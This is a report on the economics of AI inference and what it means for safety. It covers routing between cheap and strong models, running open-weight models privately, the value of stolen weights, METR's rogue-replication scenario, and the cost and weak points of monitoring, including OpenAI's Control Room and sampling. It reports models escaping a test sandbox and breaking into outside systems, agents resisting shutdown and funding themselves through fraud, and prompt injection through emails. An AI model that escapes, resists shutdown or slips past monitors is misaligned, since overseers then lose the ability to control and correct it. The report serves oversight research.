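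Renting another small model is a closer comparison. At Phi 4's late-2024 price of 12 cents per million tokens, 95 million tokens a month would cost about $11. At that rate, the card would take more than 14 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. A company whose customers already own the device avoids these costs, because the customers have bought the hardware and pay for the power. But in the email example, cutting n to zero lowers the threshold only from 2.8 million tasks to 2.5 million. Running the specialist for free makes little difference when the general model is already cheap and building the specialist costs $50,000.

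### What customers used in 2025 and 2026

Data from OpenRouter favour cheap general models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of use on the platform and found that small models (fewer than 15 billion parameters) had lost share to larger ones. Open-weight models as a whole grew to about a third of use.

*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, disputes the conclusion that demand for small models is falling. Developers design small models to run on modest hardware, and someone who runs one on their own laptop doesn't need OpenRouter. The platform's figures therefore can't measure how many models run on phones and other devices. They are better evidence of what developers choose when they buy inference from others.

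Those developers mostly bought cheap tokens in 2026. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) reports that, over about six weeks, models priced under $1 per million input tokens handled roughly 80% of the volume, and models priced at $5 or more handled 3.3%. By late November, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens, up from 31% a year earlier, but nearly three quarters of spending still went to closed models. Closed models therefore earned roughly ten times as much per token, which shows that customers were still willing to pay a high price for part of their work.

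In early December, the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were all general language models. Several have "Flash" in their names, a label companies use for faster, cheaper versions, but none specialises in one subject. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models combined. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.8 trillion. Two DeepSeek models had already led the weekly ranking for five weeks by 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

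Companies that build agents for their own business use more expensive models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 17 of the 20 agents it studied closely relied on the leading closed models. Developers tried the most powerful models available and chose among them based on results. They used open models mainly because of cost limits or data rules. In the paper's wider survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. Some sent simple steps to a smaller model, and others paired a general model with one built for chemistry or speech. Some teams also kept an old model running because a new one broke their software, so using several models doesn't always mean a company has chosen to specialise.

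### Amazon's Ergo and the use of two models

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, shows that a cheap model can be large and have many uses. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), but costs only $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Amazon sells it for programming and for office work such as checking legal documents and sorting customers' emails.

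Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that Ergo did the work about 3.5 times as fast and at a tenth of the cost, or $1.41 per task. How far it trails depends heavily on the kind of work:

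| Test in Amazon's comparison | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public programming test) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| Software tasks from Amazon's businesses | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Very long software tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |
| Scientific work at a computer's command line | 21.3 | 61.2 |

Ergo, the cheaper model, does slightly better than Opus 5.5 on one public programming test, but it solves only about a third as many of the longest tasks and of the scientific ones. The tenfold difference in price also overstates what a customer saves. If Opus costs about $14 per task, each solved task costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. If an engineer who charges $120 an hour also spends six minutes checking each attempt, the cost per solved task rises to about $20 with Ergo and $31 with Opus, and the saving falls from 87% to about a third.

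In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien compares Ergo with Opus 5.5 on an agent that turns podcast transcripts into episode pages. He reports that a run cost $0.21 to $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus. Both models finished the job, but Opus produced 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought the difference justified the higher price. He tested only one episode, but many customers might also pay another 70 or 80 cents for a better result on a task this cheap.

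A company can also use both models through routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. One way is to try the cheap model first and pass its failures to the expensive one. If c is the cheap model's cost per task, d the expensive model's cost and e the share of tasks passed on, then:

cost per task = c + e × d

Trying Ergo first and Opus 5.5 second costs 1.41 + 0.346 × 14.10, or about $6.30, less than half the cost of Opus alone. The pair should solve at least as many tasks as Opus would, provided every failure is detected. Automatic tests can often detect failures in software, but checking a legal summary might require a person or another expensive model, which could cost more than the routing saves.

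The arguments for small and large models also converge on routing. Belcak and colleagues recommend small models by default, with large ones for general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives the same advice. Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects competitive AI products to need several models, according to TechRadar's *There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon*. But routing doesn't require specialised models. A company can get most of the savings by sending each request to either a cheap general model or an expensive one, without paying F.

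### General models with narrow instructions

Cheap inference has so far led to many specialised products but far fewer specialised models. An email sorter and a programming agent may run on the same DeepSeek weights and differ only in their instructions and permissions, which an operator can change in minutes. An attacker may also be able to bypass the instructions, for instance by hiding new ones in an email that the system reads.

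A machinery monitor like those Astra designed is narrow in a stronger sense, because it never learned to read or write and so can't write attack code whatever anyone types into it. A small language model is less capable than a large one, but it may keep some of its original skills after being fine-tuned to process invoices. The safety benefit of a specialised system therefore depends on how its developer made it, and a product's description gives little indication of that.

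Belcak and colleagues hope that small models will let more organizations train their own, which could make models more varied and correlated failures less likely. That would help most if the organizations started from different base models, but low prices give them little reason to do so when one base model is clearly the best value.

Companies that combine several models often give the planning to the strongest one. In one design that Belcak and colleagues describe, a large model decides what to do and calls smaller ones as tools. Its role is close to that of the overseer that Ngo thought any collection of services would need. The large model may write only a small share of the tokens, but it decides what all the others work on, so a fault in it can do more damage than its share of the cost would suggest.

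## Who can afford to run a dangerous model outside its developer's control?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep records and switch the model off. It loses that control when somebody downloads an open-weight model or steals the weights of a closed one. In a third case, a model would run without any owner and pay for its own hardware. Inference costs money in all three cases, so its price affects who could run a model this way and on what scale.

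### The hardware for the best open-weight model

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone can download them, but few people own a computer that can run them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 60 of them just to hold the smaller version.

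A single data-centre machine should be enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a test of the earlier Kimi K3 on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Using the faster of two serving programs, the machine handled ten requests at once, each with about 64,000 tokens of input, in 100 seconds. With 200,000 tokens of input, the faster program took 225 seconds. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it should need similar hardware.

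Older chips could also run the model. Three machines with eight H100s each have 1.9 terabytes of memory in total and would cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. A lone user would pay the full amount, or about $8,000 for a week, but sharing the machines among many copies lowers the cost of each. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second and reads eight tokens for each one it writes, it needs about 9 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At 30% of their peak, the 24 chips could then run 77 copies for 62 cents an hour each. At 5%, they could run 13 copies for about $3.70 an hour each.

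Buying the same work from Moonshot costs about as much as the less efficient of these. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, such a copy costs $4.70 an hour, before any discount for text the model has recently read. Someone with ordinary work therefore has little reason to run the model privately. Running it privately most benefits people with confidential data and people whose requests a provider would refuse or report.

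### How far open-weight models are behind

Private users also have to accept a model that is somewhat behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

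Other measurements give longer lags, especially for the abilities that worry security researchers. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

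The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may be training for the public tests. If so, Raschka's figure of three months is too short for unfamiliar work. All these figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves, and including them would make the lag longer.

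People who can wait need much less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, Ergo's weights would take up 550 gigabytes and fit on one machine with eight H100s. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year.

| Model | Approximate lag | Hardware | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 24 H100s | $48 to rent |
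| Amazon Ergo | 6 months | 8 H100s | $16 to rent |
| Best model for a consumer card | Up to a year (2025 estimate) | One gaming computer | A few cents of electricity |

A lag on general tests doesn't translate directly into a lag in danger. Open models may refuse less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organization SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working attack code, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Once the weights are public, this is a more useful safeguard than a refusal, because no company can enforce a rule on somebody else's computer. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and may be able to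 restore what the developer removed.

### Whether a gaming computer could be enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that human-level AI could come to need far less hardware than one would expect from today's models. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

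By "human-level" he means as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for a mature design, about three years after people have learned how to build such a system, and he expects it to use different methods from today's language models. It therefore describes what is physically possible with good software and doesn't depend on how efficient Kimi or Claude is.

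Byrnes gives four reasons why the answer matters:

1. Some people hope that regulation and monitoring can stop anyone from building a dangerous human-level AI. This is much more plausible if the system needs thousands of data-centre chips than if it runs on a computer that hobbyists own. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold when he wrote, apparently mostly to individuals.
2. An AI that wanted to stay in power would have reason not to wipe out humanity if it needed people to keep the electricity on and make new chips. If one surviving server could control a robot, that robot could build others from scrap. If each robot needed 10,000 chips to control it, the plan would fail.
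3. Some sceptics think human-level AI will never matter because running it would take an impossible amount of computing and electricity. Byrnes notes that in 2023 anyone could rent eight Nvidia A100 chips for under $10 an hour, and that a von Neumann at that price would transform the world even if his estimate were ten times too low.
4. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, argue that developing AI sooner is safer because there will be less idle hardware for it to spread to. If a gaming computer is enough, the world already has plenty of such hardware, and hurrying no longer helps.

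### From synapses to a graphics card

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit on how much computation human-level thought requires. He starts from a report for the funder Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith's main method multiplies three quantities:

FLOP per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

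To estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain, Carlsmith multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signal per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing other methods, he thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

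Byrnes thinks the low end of each range is more realistic. He uses 10^14 synapses and 1 FLOP per signal, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. He also expects a large saving, perhaps a hundredfold, from writing software that does what neurons achieve without imitating each one, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He says he can't justify the size of this saving and doesn't rely on it. His final figure is 10^14 FLOP per second, which is about what an RTX 4090 can perform. Drexler compared narrow tasks and concluded, more cautiously, that a machine performing 10^15 FLOP per second probably exceeds the brain's capacity.

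The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was far higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a system five years after the first demonstration of human-level AI. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects the forecasters assumed no major improvement in algorithms. They may also have been answering an easier question, since a huge language model might pass Metaculus's test by brute force without being able to do original science.

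At $2 an hour for an H100 that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the estimates imply very different prices:

| Estimate | FLOP per second | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | $0.20 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $2 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10^17 | $200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | $600 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $2 million |

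These prices hold only if the chips run at full speed and have all the memory they need. Carlsmith warns that a computer that matches his figures may still not be enough, because it also has to store information and move it quickly.

### The problem of memory

Byrnes estimates how much the cortex stores by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as a person. A person's knowledge of words and facts would then take up 1 gigabyte. He thinks this knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times per second.

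In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew part of this estimate after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which would take about 3 gigabytes even when compressed. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He kept his headline probabilities because he had already allowed for a wide margin. But 100 gigabytes is four times what the card can hold, so the change matters more than he suggests, at least for a design that has to read most of its memory quickly.

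After reading a draft, Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain-like AI, objected that squeezing memory into so little space would require more computation. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a graphics card, which multiplies dense blocks of numbers, would mostly be multiplying by zero. It would also need to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second, 100 times what an RTX 4090 can fetch.

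Byrnes replies that if the brain's layout saved computation, the brain should think with fewer operations than GPT-3, and it doesn't seem to. By his figures, the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP during a 0.3-second thought, and GPT-3 does something roughly comparable with a tenth of that. This assumes that a pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as a human thought, which critics would dispute.

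Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some support to each side. At 9 × 10^13 FLOP per second, it needs almost exactly the arithmetic Byrnes predicted, but its weights take up 14 times his revised memory limit and 140 times his original one. It is less capable than von Neumann was, so it can't settle the question, but it shows that memory, rather than arithmetic, keeps the best current models off gaming computers. Byrnes thought he was most likely to be wrong if researchers missed some important principle of intelligence and made up for it with scale. Researchers may be doing that with today's large models.

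### Whether the small models matter if others have bigger ones

Byrnes thinks a careless hobbyist running AI on a gaming computer is worth worrying about even if big companies and governments always have more capable AI, because some harms depend on a system's absolute ability rather than how it compares with others. One or a few systems at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if much better systems existed elsewhere. The owners of those better systems might not use them to protect everyone. He points out that governments already have many clever people and still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

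The other objection is that the first human-level AI will barely run even on the world's largest cluster, and by the time anyone makes it efficient, people will have trustworthy AI advisers. Byrnes doubts the first part, because researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, and a university group could find a better algorithm first. He also thinks people shouldn't postpone working on the problem just because they may have good advisers later.

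Byrnes's own estimate of the computation needed for training makes the problem harder. Raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work, whereas Karnofsky calculated a ratio of several hundred million for AI. If brain-like AI had the lower ratio, people could train it on ordinary hardware as well as run it. Byrnes doesn't think this matters much, because he expects trained weights to leak sooner or later.

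### What stolen weights are worth

Ord argues that theft becomes less attractive as inference takes up more of the total cost. He imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much inference per task. Somebody who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. If T is the cost of training, M the number of tasks and c the running cost of each, the share of the total that theft saves is:

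T ÷ (T + M × c)

Suppose training costs $100 million and the thief wants to perform a billion tasks. At one cent per task, running the model costs $10 million, and theft saves 91% of the combined cost of training and running it. At $1 per task, running it costs $1 billion, and theft saves only 9%, so a company that wanted to compete with the developer would gain little from stealing the model. Likewise, an open-weight model that needs a great deal of inference to perform well is less useful to its users and less of a concern to others.

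The exception is someone who needs very few answers, like the weapons seeker in Ord's example. A thousand tasks at $1 each cost $1,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Ord adds that more models become dangerous in this case, because a weaker model can compensate by thinking longer.

Even for large-scale theft, the protection probably wouldn't last. If prices for a given ability keep falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in running cost disappears in two to three years. Ord's comparison also leaves out the value of a model that nobody supervises, which a thief can't easily buy from the developer. A state with its own data centres might value that enough to pay far more than the usual price per answer.

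Free alternatives also limit the value of stolen weights. A thief who takes the best public model gains a lead of about three months over Kimi K3.1 Pro, or six to seven months in hacking, before open models catch up. This makes stealing a general-purpose model a poor long-term investment. The theft of a model kept private because of its dangerous abilities is more worrying, since the lead could be longer and a few months might be all an attacker needs.

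Thieves can also make someone else pay for inference. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and used that much credit before anyone noticed weeks later. The developer had given METR the credit for free. The key worked only for public models on the developer's servers, so the thieves never had the weights and the developer could cut them off. But at $4.70 an hour, $600,000 would keep about 15 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro running for a year. Ord's argument assumes that whoever runs the model pays for it, which isn't always true.

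### A model that pays its own way

In November 2024, METR published an account of a danger it called rogue replication. A model's weights leave its developer's control, and agents running on those weights earn money, acquire hardware, multiply and resist attempts to shut them down. Whether such a population can grow is partly a question of its budget:

number of copies = yearly income ÷ (8,760 × hourly cost of a copy)

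METR used email fraud against businesses, a criminal market worth billions of dollars, as its example of how rogue agents could earn money. It estimated that agents with a 5% share of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR didn't expect a chip shortage to stop them, partly because gaming cards made up about a tenth of the world's inference capacity and were widely resold.

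If the agents earned $200 million a year and ran a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro at 62 cents to $3.70 an hour for each copy, they could afford between 6,000 and 37,000 copies. That is the size of a large criminal organization, but far too few to outnumber humanity. A million copies would cost $5 billion to $32 billion a year and need between 300,000 and 1.8 million H100s. For comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

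Each copy would need to earn at most $3.70 an hour to break even, so the cost of inference isn't the main obstacle. The total income available to all the copies is a tighter limit. Income from fraud doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fraudsters, and victims and banks would respond. Honest work offers a much larger market, but customers would have to trust a worker that no company or person vouches for. Hardware suppliers could also refuse to deal with such agents once they knew about them, and would have more reason to be careful as the number of agents grew.

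The population of copies could run on a cheaper model. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro costs 16 times as much as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. If running costs differ by the same factor, $200 million would support about 100,000 to 600,000 copies of the cheaper model, though each would be less able to earn enough to cover its running costs.

The first step in METR's account is that the weights get out. Two years later, that step is no longer a barrier for models a few months behind the best, because their developers publish the weights. Publication also makes the lack of an owner less important, because a criminal can deliberately run the same agents and supply the bank account and rented machines that an agent would struggle to get on its own.

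Hardware, however, has become a greater obstacle. Gaming cards helped METR's case, but they can't hold the strongest open models, so a population running those models would depend on data-centre machines. Smaller models still fit on gaming cards and keep improving. It is also unclear whether models would try any of this. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 ran on their developer's account throughout and pursued no goal beyond the exercise.

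A population of agents that could cover its own costs would still need either further abilities, such as improving its own models, or access to something dangerous before it could cause a catastrophe. Its budget shows only how many copies could be working towards one.

### Harms that need one copy and harms that need millions

For some attacks, the cost of inference is already too low to matter. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. An attacker in this position only needs a model that finishes before the update arrives, even if the defenders have a better one. If inference became 100 times more expensive, each attack would cost about $100,000. That would deter amateurs, but criminals who expected to steal millions could still pay it.

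| Harm | Copies needed | Approximate running cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dangerous answers, or a plan for a pandemic | One or a few | Up to $8,000 for a week on private machines | An individual |
| Attack code for a known flaw | One or a few | $1,000 per attack | An individual |
| Fraud on the scale METR described | Thousands | $200 million a year | The agents themselves, if the income holds up |
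| A population that rivals a large country's workforce | Tens of millions or more | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year at $3.70 an hour | At most a few governments and companies |

The first row gives the cost of asking a model for help. Current models may not be able to supply a workable plan, and a person would still need materials and laboratory skills. As models improve, though, price will do almost nothing to stop a determined individual from getting such help.

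When a harm requires a huge number of copies of a model, a tenfold fall in the price of inference lets a rogue group afford ten times as many, but so can the police, banks and software companies trying to stop it. The objection that only relative ability matters, which Byrnes rejected, is therefore stronger for these harms than for a pandemic or a single attack.

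## What overseers can see under each pattern of deployment, and what it costs

Police, software companies and regulators can respond to a dangerous AI system only if somebody notices it. Whoever controls the hardware usually holds the only full record of what a model has done, so the chance that anyone notices depends on where the model runs. It also depends on price, because reading the record costs money and models that are cheap to run produce a lot to read.

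| Pattern of deployment | Who holds the logs | Who can halt or update the system | Whom a regulator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few costly agents in a developer's data centres | The developer | The developer | A handful of companies |
| Millions of hosted copies | The host, plus each customer for its own use | The host for all copies, each customer for its own | Developers, hosts and business customers |
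| Downloaded models on private hardware | The user, if anyone | Only the user | The developer before release, then any cloud company that rents out the hardware |
| Embedded systems | The device or its maker | The maker when the device is online, otherwise the owner | The maker and the seller |

### Agents in a developer's own data centres

A developer that runs an agent on its own chips can see more than anyone else. It can record everything the agent reads and writes, including reasoning that customers don't normally see. It can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each token.

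OpenAI changed how it uses this access several times in 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March the company was reviewing its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended. Its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read the agents' reasoning and actions and sent suspicious cases to staff. Such a review can uncover a break-in but comes too late to stop it.

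In July, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets out the monitoring rules that followed. OpenAI now had to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it had to monitor every use with tools. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the jobs it considered riskiest and left out some training runs with tools.

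OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. The probes are small detectors that check activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to systems that use much more computation.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the job if they can't. Stopping the job is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how it works:

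1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. By November it covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to others.

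A copy that writes 50 tokens per second can produce about three pages in 35 seconds, and 300 pages in the hour that OpenAI allows for sending an alert and investigating it. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do, although the monitors can pause some jobs without waiting for staff. An hour is still short compared with the longest of Anthropic's 2026 break-in runs, which lasted 34 hours. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testing by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July.

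### Millions of hosted copies

A company that sells access to its models has much the same technical control over them. It can block one customer or withdraw a model completely, which stops every copy on its servers. But withdrawing a model also stops the work of every business that depends on it, so that is a harder decision than pausing a research job.

The host can read what its model writes but sees only part of what happens as a result. Customers can see what the agent did to their files or accounts, but usually not the activations or the full reasoning. OpenAI has connected these two views with a monitor that follows an agent's whole session and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

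When agents run on different companies' servers, no single host can see the whole of an interaction between them. In the simulated markets where AI-run companies undercut one another until most went bankrupt, each company's log would have contained little more than a series of price cuts. Someone would have to combine the logs to see the price war, and real competitors have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

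Open-weight models split the records among more companies, because many can host the same weights and the developer sees none of their logs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, companies that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would cover people that rules for developers miss, but it would give regulators far more organizations to supervise.

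### Downloaded models and embedded systems

Someone who runs a downloaded model can turn off logging, remove any filter that came with it and ignore every update. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. A regulator's best chance to act is therefore before the developer releases the weights, when it can still require tests or changes. Afterwards, it has to look for the people who misuse the model or the companies that supply their hardware.

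Expensive inference makes it easier for overseers to trace who is running a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a data-centre machine, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud company would at least have an account and a payment to trace. Someone running a smaller model on their own gaming computer leaves no such records. As small models improve, people can do more of what once required rented machines without any outside company knowing.

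Embedded systems also run on hardware that other people own, but they have an identifiable maker with a product to protect. Regulators can use their ordinary powers over unsafe goods. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and delivered the remedy as a software update over the internet. Since 2021, American regulators have also required carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

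These powers work best when a failure is visible and the device can receive updates. A crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, but a phone assistant that gives slightly biased advice to millions of people may leave no sign that anyone would report. A device without a connection keeps running its old model until the owner acts, possibly years after the maker has gone out of business, though its limited hardware restricts what the model can do.

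### The price of reading what a model writes

Monitoring overhead is what an operator spends on checking a system, as a share of what it spends on running it. If an AI monitor reads an agent's output, then:

monitoring overhead = share of output read × monitor's price per token read ÷ agent's price per token written

The following illustrative examples assume that the monitor reads everything. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read a million tokens, which costs $2,500 at $50 an hour.

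| Monitor | Price per million tokens read | Overhead on an agent at $20 per million | Overhead on an agent at $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.20 | 1% | 17% |
| Stronger model | $4 | 20% | 333% |
| Person | $2,500 | 125 times the agent's cost | About 2,100 times the agent's cost |

The overhead depends on the ratio of the monitor's price to the agent's, so it stays the same if both fall at the same rate. It rises when an agent gets cheaper but still needs a strong monitor. A model that costs $1.20 per million tokens can be capable enough to hide a flaw in a complicated program, and a monitor that costs $0.20 may not understand the program well enough to find it. Using the $4 monitor would more than quadruple the total bill.

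To judge whether an action was reasonable, a monitor may also have to read the files and web pages that the agent read. If an agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, a monitor that reads all of this processes nine tokens for each token of output, and the 17% becomes 150%. The agent's operator pays for the input too, so monitoring is a smaller share of the whole bill. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's list prices, writing a million tokens and reading eight million costs $26. A monitor priced at $0.20 per million tokens would cost $1.80 to read all nine million, or 7% of that.

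Rereading can cost more still. If a monitor rereads the whole session after each of an agent's 100 equally long steps, it reads each token about 50 times on average. That would raise the 1% overhead in the cheapest example to about 50%. Operators can avoid most of this extra cost by reusing the monitor's stored results or reviewing the session less often.

### Reading a sample

An operator can also save money by reading only some sessions. If it reads a random share s of them, n sessions contain harmful behaviour and the monitor recognizes that behaviour whenever it reads it, then:

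chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If s is 1%, the operator has a 99% chance of catching a problem that occurs in 500 sessions, but only a 1% chance of catching one that occurs in a single session. Sampling therefore works well against harms that need many copies, such as large-scale fraud, or a fault that every copy shares. It works poorly against one person who asks for help with a weapon, because the operator would have to read every session to be sure of seeing the request.

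Layered monitoring tries to get the benefit of reading everything at a much lower price. Suppose, again for illustration, that a probe costing $0.02 per million tokens checks all the output of the $1.20 agent. It passes 1% of the tokens to the $4 monitor, and staff read one token in 100,000. The cost per million tokens is then:

$0.02 + 1% × $4 + 0.001% × $2,500 = $0.085

The overhead is about 7%, and staff account for less than a third of it. If the price of the agent and both AI monitors fell tenfold while wages stayed the same, staff alone would add 21% and the total would be about 26%. The operator would then have to ask staff to read a smaller share or accept that human monitors cost more than AI monitors.

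Overseers can also run short of human readers. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second all day produces as much text as 27 people can read in eight-hour shifts. For 3 million copies, reading just one token in 100,000 would take about 800 full-time staff. People overseeing a large population therefore read almost entirely what other AI systems have selected, and a failure in that selection can hide a problem from everyone.

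The formula doesn't work for embedded systems, because the maker pays nothing for inference once it has sold the device. A phone that generates 17 tokens per second for an hour a day writes about 61,000 tokens a day. Reading them with the $0.20 monitor would cost about $4.50 a year per phone, or $450 million for 100 million phones. The maker would also have to collect private text that many owners chose to keep on the device. A probe could run on the phone instead, but it couldn't alert anyone while the phone was offline.

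### What monitoring has cost in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for hosted models. Its first Constitutional Classifiers are models that check requests and answers for dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. They defend mainly against universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that make a model break its rules on many different questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that an updated version still raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Participants in a public contest that offered rewards for breaking the system also found one universal jailbreak.

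This is about the overhead one would expect from a separate model reading everything. Anthropic researchers estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add roughly 25% to inference costs. They then tried reusing calculations the larger model was already doing. Their best method added only as much computation as one extra layer of the network, which is a little over 1% in a model with 80 layers.

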